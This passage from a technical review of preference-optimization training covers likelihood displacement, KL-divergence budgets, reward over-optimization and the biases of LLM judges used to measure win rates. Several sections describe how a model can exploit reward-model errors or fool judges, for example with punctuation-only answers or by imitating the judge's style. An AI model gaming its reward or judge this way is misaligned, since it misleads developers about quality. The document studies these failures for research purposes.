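Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Their most worrying example comes from safety training, where they tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, though both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the chosen one. If both had the same label, a reward model was used to choose between them.

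DPO was intended to make the models refuse more often, but it made them refuse less. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test prompts. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered that of the other, and some of the lost probability went to responses that complied with the request.

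To predict which pairs cause this, they derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's internal representations over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. Then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

This score has the same form as the earlier condition for a falling chosen likelihood, but uses representations instead of gradients. A developer can compute it for a whole dataset in one pass before training starts.

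The CHES score was tested by training three models on sets of 512 pairs taken from different points in its ranking. In each model, sets with higher scores produced larger drops in chosen likelihood, in exactly the predicted order, and the sets with the lowest scores raised it. Two simpler measures of similarity, one of them based on how many edits would turn one response into the other, didn't predict the drops.

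Keeping only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores made refusal rates rise instead of fall. This filtering also greatly reduced the amount of training, but that alone would have left the rates near where they started. Adding a likelihood term to the loss also prevented the drop, though refusal rates rose less than with filtering. Training on a separate set of human-labeled responses avoided both the fall in chosen likelihood and the drop in refusals.

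In these experiments, changes that protected the likelihood of chosen responses also protected the outcome, which is the kind of evidence needed to establish a trial-level association. But the experiments covered only a few interventions, two models and one narrow task. CHES predicts the fall in likelihood, not the harm. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

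### A positive chosen reward in tool calling

In 2026, *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* reported the strongest claim in favor of chosen likelihood as a signal. It trained Qwen3.5-9B on 161 preference pairs and compared the 16 DPO configurations mentioned earlier on customer-service tasks. A positive implicit reward for the chosen responses, meaning that they had become more likely than under the reference model, was more informative than either the margin or accuracy. The paper gives figures for three configurations:

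| | Deployed | Overfit | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Training steps | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Chosen reward | +0.03 | −0.28 | −1.16 |
| Margin | 2.83 | 3.93 | 5.05 |
| Reward accuracy | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| Result | gains in airline, retail and banking | banking score fell to 0.01 | severe forgetting in airline and retail |

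Accuracy is useless here because the worst configuration has the highest accuracy. The case against the margin is less clear, since the configuration with the smallest margin is also the one with the highest chosen reward. Any advantage of chosen reward over a reversed margin, which favors smaller values, must come from the 13 configurations that the table leaves out.

Developers can compare the sign of the chosen reward across settings because it doesn't depend on $\beta$. But zero isn't an established threshold. The deployed configuration was only just above it, and the rule was identified after the results were known. The best and second configurations differ only in the number of steps, so the chosen reward may just reflect too much training. Without error bars, the deployed configuration's increase in average score from 0.338 to 0.355 could be chance, though the collapse in banking is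 harder to dismiss.

### What could explain the disagreement?

The studies may disagree partly because they cover different parts of the curve. At eight pairs per step, training goes through the 161 tool-calling pairs about five times in 100 steps and more than seven times in 150. Those models may already have been at or past the peak, where Rafailov and colleagues would also expect a further fall in likelihood to accompany worse results. A study that covers only the part of the curve past the peak would find that higher chosen likelihood accompanies better results.

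The type of task also seems to matter. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with DPO-PG, a variant that adjusts each gradient step to raise the likelihood of chosen responses without raising that of rejected ones. They trained Mistral-7B on two instruction datasets and tested the resulting models on open-ended requests.

| | DPO, four values of $\beta$ | DPO-PG |
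|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard win rate, first dataset | 18.5–23.4% | 19.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate, second dataset | 25.4–30.0% | 24.0% |
| WildBench Elo, first dataset | 1142–1147 | 1130 |
| WildBench Elo, second dataset | 1137–1149 | 1130 |

DPO-PG usually did worse than DPO on these tests, although with a gap of 19 Elo points the higher-rated model wins only about 53% of comparisons. It did better than DPO on eight question-answering benchmarks that mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and the trend was similar for Gemma-2-9B. This evidence is more convincing than a comparison between separate studies, because the same change to training, on the same model and data, affected the two kinds of task in opposite directions. It also agrees with the trivia results of Shi and colleagues.

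Won and colleagues explain the difference by how widely the preferences spread probability across responses. Instruction-following data rewards many qualities, so learning from it should broaden the model's distribution and lower the probability of responses that were already likely. The entropy estimates behind this explanation are not very reliable. On the first dataset, the DPO setting with the lowest entropy estimate had the best Arena-Hard score, contrary to the theory, and they marked that estimate as a possible outlier.

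A simpler explanation is that tasks differ in how many answers are acceptable. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024) proposed this after comparing DPO with KTO and NCA, two losses under which the chosen reward kept rising. The fine-tuned 7B model averaged 46.5 on tests of coding, math and other reasoning. DPO lowered the average to 44.5, while KTO raised it to 48.8 and NCA to 48.1. KTO also had the highest final chosen reward and DPO the lowest. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024), which introduced NCA, suggests using NCA for math and coding and considering DPO for tasks such as summarization and role-playing. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) made the same argument about reasoning after finding that the chosen reward stopped growing late in DPO training while the rejected reward dropped sharply.

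Three losses on one model are weak evidence for a ranking. DPO also improved the 7B model's scores on multi-turn tasks even though the reward for chosen responses fell. At 70B, NCA scored slightly higher than KTO, while DPO training failed completely because its rewards fell without limit.

Still, we can check the reasoning behind the explanation with numbers. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers 60% of the time, each equally likely. Suppose also that the chosen one then loses half its probability, and every other response, good or bad, gains in proportion to its own probability.

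| Number of acceptable answers | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in chosen log-probability | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Chance of an acceptable answer afterwards | 30% | 57% | 59% |

The same fall in chosen likelihood halves the success rate when there is one right answer but hardly changes it when there are twenty. Choosing the right tool call or solving an equation is closer to having one right answer, while summarizing a post is closer to having twenty.

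The refusal experiments show that this can't be the whole explanation. A model can refuse a request in many acceptable ways, yet refusal rates collapsed. In the table, only one acceptable answer loses probability, but if a model represents all refusals similarly, their probabilities can fall together. Having many good answers helps only if the others keep or gain probability when the chosen one loses it.

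To tell whether a falling likelihood of chosen responses signals a decline in quality, researchers have to look at the responses that gained probability. Razin and colleagues could do this for unsafe prompts because a judge can sort the responses into refusals and non-refusals. For general tasks, they found it difficult to describe which responses gain probability or to say whether those responses are as good as the chosen ones.

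## Does distance from the reference model predict the decline?

KL divergence means the same thing when $\beta$ or the loss function changes, and researchers have fitted curves relating it to quality in both RLHF and direct alignment. A developer might use such a curve to predict where quality will peak, or stop each run when it reaches a set KL limit. The curves fit finished runs well, but there is much less evidence that they can predict a peak in advance or that one limit suits different kinds of runs. A small KL divergence also doesn't rule out serious harm.

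### A curve in the square root of KL

In their RLHF experiments, Gao and colleagues expressed quality as a function of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. They used the square root because KL grows with the square of a small change to the model. Their formulas for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the initial model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The second formula can't be right at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, but a similar formula without the flaw extrapolated worse.

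Setting the slopes to zero gives the peaks:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak KL | 7.4 times the peak KL |

Rafailov and colleagues fit the reinforcement learning formula to their direct alignment runs, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so taking the square root of KL matters more to the fit than including the logarithm.

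The quadratic and logarithmic curves differ mainly beyond the peak. If both start from zero gain and peak at the same point, then at four times the peak KL the quadratic gain is back to zero, while the logarithmic curve retains 61% of its peak gain. Both fit the measured win rates about equally well, so we can't tell from those fits how fast quality falls at higher KL.

### Describing a curve and forecasting its peak

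Gao and colleagues tested a forecast for best-of-n. They chose the formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, where KL is about 6 nats, and it predicted the results well when they later ran the experiment up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the constants to low-KL data and extrapolated to higher KL, but they had already seen the high-KL data when they chose the formula.

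Rafailov and colleagues fitted their curves to the complete results, so they tested only whether the formula describes the runs. Forecasting a peak is harder, because curves that look the same early on can peak far apart. Here are two invented curves that both follow the reinforcement learning formula, with gains in percentage points of win rate:

| | KL 1 | KL 4 | KL 9 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
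| Curve A ($a=12.5$, $b=5$) | 12.5 | 18.1 | 21.0 | 22.4 at KL 20 |
| Curve B ($a=12.1$, $b=4.4$) | 12.1 | 18.1 | 21.8 | 25.3 at KL 33 |

Up to a KL of 9, the curves' win rates differ by less than one percentage point. A win rate measured on 256 prompts has a margin of error of about six points, so a developer couldn't tell which curve a run was following.

This mistake would have little effect, though. If the run follows curve A and the developer trains until KL reaches 33, the gain is still 21.6 points, less than a point below the peak. A rough forecast is good enough when the top of the curve is this flat, unless the run ends at several times the KL at the peak or quality falls faster than the formula predicts.

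### Does a KL budget carry over to other runs?

The best evidence for a KL budget comes from varying the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on the KL the model had reached, whatever the penalty, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. In direct alignment, Rafailov and colleagues fitted their curves to runs with different values of $\beta$, and the good fit suggests that a budget may carry over from one $\beta$ to another.

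A distance budget doesn't carry over as well between model sizes. The 1B Pythia model began to decline much sooner than the 6.9B one, so a budget based on the small model would stop the large one too early, and a budget based on the large model would let the small one decline. The loss function matters too, since the 6.9B runs with IPO have no clear peak to base a budget on.

In RLHF, by contrast, models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL when Gao and colleagues trained them against the same reward model. But in their reinforcement learning fits, $a$ stayed constant and $b$ fell as the reward model grew, which moved the peak to a higher KL. This may explain the difference from direct alignment, where one network is both the language model and the implicit reward model, so changing its size affects both. The explanation is tentative because the RLHF comparison included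 only two language model sizes.

KL is even less useful for comparing optimization methods. Reinforcement learning required far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimize. Best-of-n stays close to the initial model, with a KL of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which grows very slowly with $n$. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, each step starts from the model that the previous step produced, and KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use KL to compare how much two methods have optimized. Some changes to a model increase KL without affecting quality, and a small, targeted change can substantially alter the model's behavior while adding little KL.

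Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the two methods look more alike. Direct alignment has no equally good substitute for the proxy score, because the scale of the implicit reward depends on $\beta$ and the loss function. A KL budget therefore has to be set separately for each group of runs that share a base model, loss and data but differ in, for example, $\beta$.

### Why a small KL doesn't rule out harm

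Suppose a model behaves exactly like the reference model 95% of the time, but in the other 5% of cases it writes one particular bad response. The reference model writes that response once in a million times. The KL divergence is approximately

$$0.05\log\frac{0.05}{10^{-6}}+0.95\log 0.95\approx 0.54-0.05=0.49\text{ nats}.$$

Choosing the best of three responses gives a KL of 0.43 from the reference model, and choosing the best of four gives 0.64. By this measure, a model that fails on every twentieth request is about as far from the reference as best-of-n sampling with a very small n.

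A probability of one in a million isn't unusual for a specific piece of text. A ten-token response has roughly that probability if each token has a one-in-four chance. A modest error is also enough to produce such a model. With $\beta=0.1$, suppose the implicit reward for the bad response is too high by 1.1 compared with everything else, as if raters preferred it to an ordinary response 75% of the time. The exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective then generates the bad response 5.6% of the time.

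Limiting KL provides some protection, because by Pinsker's inequality no category of responses can gain more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ in probability. But at 0.49 nats this allows a gain of about 50 percentage points. To guarantee a gain of at most one point, a developer would have to keep KL below 0.0002 nats, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

KL is better at limiting text that the reference model would practically never write. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for token sequences that a reward model scores highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2 Chat. A model that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats from Llama 2 Chat, while its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The responses to worry about are bad ones that the reference model could plausibly write, because KL limits them less.

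### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL close to zero and no real improvement.

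To see how, take responses with a proxy reward above $t$ and raise their total probability to $1/t$. This adds at least about 1 to the average proxy reward. The KL cost depends on how rare those responses were:

| Chance of a reward above $t$ | KL cost at $t=100$ | KL cost at $t=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With a heavy tail, the same gain gets cheaper as the model concentrates on more extreme errors. With a light tail, it doesn't.

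The proof shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also checked two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found rewards that looked mostly light-tailed. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, as Kwa and colleagues assume, then loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without bound. Real reward models can still cause over-optimization. They suggest this happens because the errors do depend on quality, with the features that earn an undeserved score also making the response worse.

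The heavy-tail problem is mainly a concern for RLHF, because the implicit reward in direct alignment can't have a heavy upper tail. The ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ averages 1 over the reference model's own responses to a prompt, so at most a fraction $e^{-t}$ of them can have a ratio above $e^t$. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of that ratio, so very high values are exponentially rare. The 5% example is still possible, because it requires only one moderate error.

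### Coverage and the χ² penalty

KL is small in the 5% example because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the coverage measure introduced earlier uses the ratio itself. If the preference pairs come from the reference model, this measure is $C^\pi=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It equals 1 for the reference model and about 2,500 for the model in the 5% example, where the bad response alone contributes $0.05^2/10^{-6}$. Apart from a constant and a scaling factor, $C^\pi$ is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

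Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that χ² is the right penalty because it limits how wrong a learned reward can be about a new model. Let $e(y)$ be the error of the learned reward. In simplified form, the argument is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right]\le\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

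The last factor, $\varepsilon$, is the learned reward's typical error on the reference model's own responses, where the data are. Suppose the learned reward is perfect except that it overrates the bad response by 1. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, so the reward looks almost perfect on the data. But it overstates the average quality of the model in the 5% example by 0.05, or 50 times $\varepsilon$, as the bound allows.

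Subtracting a penalty of $\beta C^\pi$ keeps this under control. However far the model moves,

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}-\beta C^\pi\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

A KL penalty gives no such limit, because KL can remain small while $C^\pi$ is enormous.

Two kinds of guarantee describe how many preference pairs a method needs to match a good comparison model. Under single-policy concentrability, the number depends only on how well the data cover that comparison model. Under all-policy concentrability, it depends on the worst-covered model that training could produce. DPO has only the second kind of guarantee, so a response missing from the data can ruin the result even when the data cover a good solution well.

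Huang and colleagues turned the argument into a training method, χPO, which changes one line of DPO by replacing the log-ratio $\log t$, where $t=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with $t+\log t$. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the optimum under a KL penalty can multiply a response's reference probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, compared with roughly $1+R/\beta$ for χPO. The bad response whose reward is 1.1 too high has a probability of about 0.001% under χPO's optimum at $\beta=0.1$, compared with 5.6% under the KL penalty.

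Their own example has one safe response of quality 0.5, which the reference model writes half the time, and two rare responses, one excellent (quality 1) and one worthless (quality 0). Nearly all other responses are worthless. Let each rare response have a probability of 0.0005, and collect 1,000 pairs. About 14% of the time, the data include neither rare response, so nothing in them can show which one is excellent. If the learned reward has the two the wrong way round, the mean quality at the optimum is:

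| | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| χPO | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The reference model scores 0.25. DPO does well at the larger $\beta$, better than χPO, but fails completely at the smaller one. In a more elaborate construction, Huang and colleagues prove that DPO fails at every $\beta$ and that adding a fine-tuning term to its loss does not prevent this.

They also trained Pythia 1B on the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge and three seeds per setting:

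| Win rate after | DPO, $\beta=0.05$ | χPO, $\beta=0.05$ | DPO, $\beta=0.005$ | χPO, $\beta=0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 55.8% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 2 epochs | 50.3% | 56.1% | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 4 epochs | 38.0% | 48.0% | 0.5% | 51.6% |

χPO held up much better, although it too lost more than eight points by the fourth epoch at the larger $\beta$. The comparison doesn't show that χ² is a better measure of distance than KL. At the same $\beta$, the χPO models also had a much lower KL, so some of the benefit may come simply from moving less. A fairer test would compare the two methods at equal KL.

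The guarantee for χPO also assumes that the reference model generated the responses in the preference pairs. Barla and colleagues object that this assumption often fails in practice, as with UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models. The χ² penalty then measures distance from the wrong distribution, so it can discourage responses that the data cover well and permit ones that the data don't cover but the reference model often generates. Developers can't easily correct for this, because they don't have the probabilities that proprietary models such as GPT-4 assigned to their responses. Barla and colleagues propose an ensemble method that doesn't need those probabilities.

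### How accurately can KL be measured?

The usual estimate of reverse KL is the average of $\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over fresh samples from the policy. This equals the average implicit reward of those samples divided by $\beta$, so reverse KL isn't an independent check on the implicit reward. The estimate is correct on average, but it can be negative by chance, even though the true KL is never negative.

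Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured the error for a GPT-2 model that they had trained with DPO to write positive movie reviews. They generated 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts and compared several estimators. These are the results when each estimate uses one sample per prompt:

| Estimator | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
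|---|---|---|
| Average log-ratio | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| Log-ratio plus correction | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| Exact KL at each token | 6.76 | 0.11 |

The simple average is already precise. With 256 prompts, the number Rafailov and colleagues used, its standard deviation would be about 0.23 for a similar model, or 3% of the total. These figures leave out variation from the choice of prompts, but sampling noise in KL is clearly a smaller problem than noise in win rates.

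The second estimator is common in RLHF software because it is never negative. It adds $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1$ to each log-ratio. This correction averages zero in theory, but the trained model occasionally wrote a negative review that had been likely before training, and the ratio for that sample was huge. Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean to numerical instability in computing the ratio. The estimator is most likely to fail when a model has moved far from the reference, which is also when over-optimization is most likely.

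The third estimator, which they propose, uses the sampled text only as context. At each position, it calculates the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions given the text so far, then adds the results. The estimate can't be negative, takes little extra computation and has its variance reduced by about as much as doubling the number of samples would.

Software errors can also distort KL unnoticed. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in TRL, a widely used training library, that affected GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The code's bias correction for the KL term used an average over the whole sequence instead of a separate ratio for each token. The loss fell normally, and the bug was discovered only when a contributor compared the code with a published specification.

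Response length makes a KL budget harder to set. The KL of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a shift of 0.05 nats per token gives 5 nats for a 100-token summary and 15 nats for a 300-token answer. If responses grow longer during training, as earlier work cited by Rafailov and colleagues found for DPO, KL can rise even when the shift per token stays the same. A budget in total nats that works for short summaries may be far too strict for long answers. Dividing by length would help but would also dilute a large change at a few important tokens.

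Finally, forward and reverse KL respond to different failures. Compare the 5% example with a model that has almost stopped writing half of the reference model's usual responses, so that they make up only 0.1% of its output:

| | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a rare bad response 5% of the time | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Nearly stops writing half of the usual responses | 0.69 | 2.8 |

Forward KL barely rises when the model starts writing the new bad response, because it averages over text from the reference model, which almost never contains that response. A developer who estimates forward KL from the chosen likelihood, to avoid generating new text, could therefore miss the change. In the second case, reverse KL can't exceed 0.69 even if those responses disappear entirely, whereas forward KL would grow without limit.

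## Are held-out win rates a valid measure of quality?

Win rate is closer to the true outcome than margins, likelihood or KL divergence, because it is based on text the model writes. If training has moved probability to bad responses that no preference pair contains, those responses turn up in the sample and the judge can mark them down. But the judge is usually another language model, so win rate is a proxy for human preference, which is itself a proxy for whether a response is correct or useful.

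### The theoretical case for win rate

*Preference learning made easy* proves that a form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both what people prefer and how often the model writes each response. The proof assumes two conditions:

- If there is one prompt, and the model and its competitor each always write the same response, the score is an increasing function $h$ of the probability that people prefer the model's response.
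- Scores average. A model that behaves like model 1 in 70% of cases and like model 2 in the rest gets 70% of model 1's score plus 30% of model 2's. The same holds for mixtures of prompts and of competitors.

Any model is a mixture of single responses, so the averaging condition extends the simple case to all models. The score must be

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\Big[h\big(p(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

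where $y_0$ is the competitor's response. With $h(p)=p$, this is the ordinary win rate. Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy fail the averaging condition because they weight responses by how often they appear in the dataset, not by how often the model writes them.

The theorem doesn't determine $h$, and the choice can change which model ranks higher. Suppose people prefer model A's response to the competitor's 60% of the time on every prompt. They prefer model B's response 90% of the time on half the prompts and 25% of the time on the other half. Model A has the higher win rate, 60% against 57.5%. But if $h$ is the log-odds, which under Bradley-Terry amounts to comparing average rewards, model B scores higher, 0.55 against 0.41. Under Bradley-Terry, the same model is best for every choice of $h$, but real checkpoints fall short of it, so their order can depend on $h$.

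The averaging condition is also open to dispute because it rules out scores such as the average over only the worst 5% of a model's responses, which a developer worried about rare but serious failures might want. A suitable $h$, such as the logarithm, can penalize strongly dispreferred responses more heavily, but the ordinary win rate does not. If people prefer a model 55% of the time in 95% of cases and never in the other 5%, its ordinary win rate is 52%, so it looks like an improvement even though one response in twenty is bad.

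The paper recommends choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of loss, since a checkpoint with lower loss can produce worse responses. This advice follows from the theory. The main experiments compare training methods, not ways of choosing checkpoints, so they don't test this advice directly. The theorem also concerns the preferences of the people who matter to the developer, which a model judge only estimates.

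### How well do model judges match human votes?

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested five current judges on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. The comparisons covered nine models, and each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. The judges' agreement with individual votes was low, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

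Errors on single answers can cancel out when a judge ranks whole models, but this happened only for some judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of models as the voters did. GPT-6 Luna agreed with the voters on only 21, little better than guessing, though it ran with reasoning turned off and might do better with it on.

Collecting more verdicts didn't make the poor judges reliable. The voters had a clear favorite in 23 pairs of models. Haiku and Flash-Lite each identified it reliably from 25 verdicts in 22 of those pairs, while identifying it from human votes took at least 50 votes in eight of them. Luna failed to identify the favorite reliably in 16 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts.

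Adding a second judge helped mainly by exposing a bad one. Luna and another judge reached the same clear conclusion on only eight of the 23 pairs, and they were right on seven of those. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23, including the one that both got wrong. Without human votes, a developer can't tell such a shared mistake from a correct result.

A judge trained on human votes may predict human preferences better than a general-purpose model. Arena, the company that runs the voting site, reported that its reward model was 8 to 10% more accurate at this than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

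These studies compare models from different companies. Checkpoints from the same run are more alike, so a judge's biases should affect them more equally. But they also differ less in quality, so a small change in the judge's errors can outweigh the quality difference.

### Errors that differ between the two models

Schultzberg derives how judge errors affect the measured gain when the judge passes or fails each response. The judge's sensitivity $Se$ is the chance that it passes a good response, and its specificity $Sp$ is the chance that it fails a bad one. If both are the same for the old and new models, the measured gain is the true gain $\tau$ multiplied by $Se+Sp-1$. In that case, an imperfect judge that is better than chance shrinks the measured gain but keeps its sign.

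If the judge's accuracy differs between the models, the measured gain is

$$(Se_0+Sp_0-1)\,\tau+\eta_e\,p_1-\eta_p\,(1-p_1).$$

Here $Se_0$ and $Sp_0$ apply to the old model, $p_1$ is the new model's true share of good responses, and $\eta_e$ and $\eta_p$ are the differences in sensitivity and specificity, new minus old. Suppose the true share of good responses rises from 63% to 65%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on the old model. If its sensitivity is three points lower on the new model, the measured gain in percentage points is

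$$0.85\times 2.0-0.03\times 65=1.70-1.95=-0.25.$$

A real improvement of two points looks like a slight loss. Using more prompts makes this error more likely, because it reduces the random error that sometimes offsets the bias. In a similar case with a true gain of 1.6 points, Schultzberg found that 1,000 prompts per model gave the wrong sign 58% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, the rate would be about 76%.

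Human labels on responses from both models can reveal the bias, but estimating the difference in sensitivity with a standard error of one point would require labeling about 1,800 good responses from each model. If the developer knows only that sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most three points between the models, the measured loss of 0.25 points could reflect a true change anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

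The same arithmetic works for win rates. Here is an invented run in which the judge comes to favor the model's style as training continues:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 55% | 50% |
| Judge picks the model when people prefer it | 75% | 80% |
| Judge picks the model when people don't | 25% | 30% |
| Measured win rate | 52.5% | 55% |

The model has become worse, but its measured win rate has gone up. A developer who relies on the judge would keep training past the peak in quality.

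### Which biases could cause this?

Length may distort win rates, because DPO often makes responses longer and model judges tend to favor longer ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this bias varies between model families, so a correction that works for one judge may not work for another. It also measured a bias toward formatting and other stylistic features, ranging from 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias, including length, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several.

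Rich formatting and fake references sway human judges as well as model judges, according to earlier work that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites. Replacing the model judge with human raters therefore wouldn't remove every bias toward style.

Bias toward whichever response comes first is easier to handle. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) found that four families of older open models reversed 55% of their verdicts when the order of the responses changed. The newer judges in Han and Kim's study were consistent 79 to 89% of the time. If the developer randomizes the order, this bias pulls all win rates toward 50% but doesn't favor either model.

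Judges may also favor their own family of models. Awuni and colleagues had Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models judge one another's responses, though no model judged its own. Qwen wrote the best responses and Yi the worst, so a judge's preference for or against its own family could reflect quality rather than bias. To account for this, they compared how different judges scored the same family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen responses 62% support, compared with an average of 54% from the other three judges. Across all four families, judges gave their own family an average of 6.7 points more support than the other judges did.

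Much of this advantage may come from familiarity. A judge assigned about twice the probability to tokens in its own family's responses as to tokens in other responses. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity was the cause. If it was, a model could raise its win rate simply by learning to write more like its judge.

The evidence on whether LLM judges favor their own responses is mixed. In *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026), Arena reported that judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. But a judge may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard. To account for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes measuring how often the judge picks equally wrong answers from another model of similar ability. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*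 (2026) tested ten recent judges. Some scored their own responses higher than others' and some scored them lower, and the apparent self-preference disappeared with proper controls. Han and Kim also found effects in both directions, with Claude Opus 5.5 favoring Anthropic's models and Claude Haiku 4.5 disfavoring them. A developer therefore can't assume that one correction for self-preference will work for every judge.

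A judge can give a high score to a response that doesn't answer the question. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that strong models used as judges often accepted answers consisting only of punctuation or an empty opening phrase. The test measured how often judges marked such answers correct, not how often the answers won comparisons.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) reports that recalibrating the judge can reduce several biases at once. The guarantee covers only biases that the method's description of the responses can capture, so it may not cover bias caused by a style that first appears late in a training run.

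### When one model labels the data and judges the result

Developers often use a language model to choose the preferred responses in the training data. If the same model then judges the win rate, training has already fitted the policy to that model's preferences, including any for length or formatting that people don't share. Using a related model as the judge may not remove the problem. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges favor models trained on data from a model related to the judge, and that this bias is harder to detect than those identified in earlier studies.

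Using the same judge to label the training preferences and to decide win rates can still make sense in an experiment, as in *Preference learning made easy*, because it gives researchers a known standard for testing whether a method optimizes the preferences in its data. But the results don't show whether people would like the responses.

When the same model labels the training preferences and judges the win rates, an improvement is less convincing, because the policy has learned from the judge's preferences and we would expect the scores to be lenient. A decline at later checkpoints can be more convincing than it would be with a separate judge, because a mismatch between the labeler's preferences and the judge's can't explain it.

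### Do people prefer correct answers?

Even a perfect estimate of human preference can miss errors that readers don't notice. In July 2026, Arena added a measure of factual accuracy to its rankings. Its software extracted over two million checkable claims from answers that users had voted on, and search agents estimated the probability that each claim was true. Across models, preference and factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation. Preference scores had risen at nearly all AI companies, but OpenAI was the only one whose models had steadily become more accurate.

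In ordinary text conversations, about 87% of claims were true, and the average response made five. If errors were independent, about half of responses with five claims would contain at least one error. Few users would check all five claims before voting, and a long answer with many factual claims can win a vote partly because it looks thorough.

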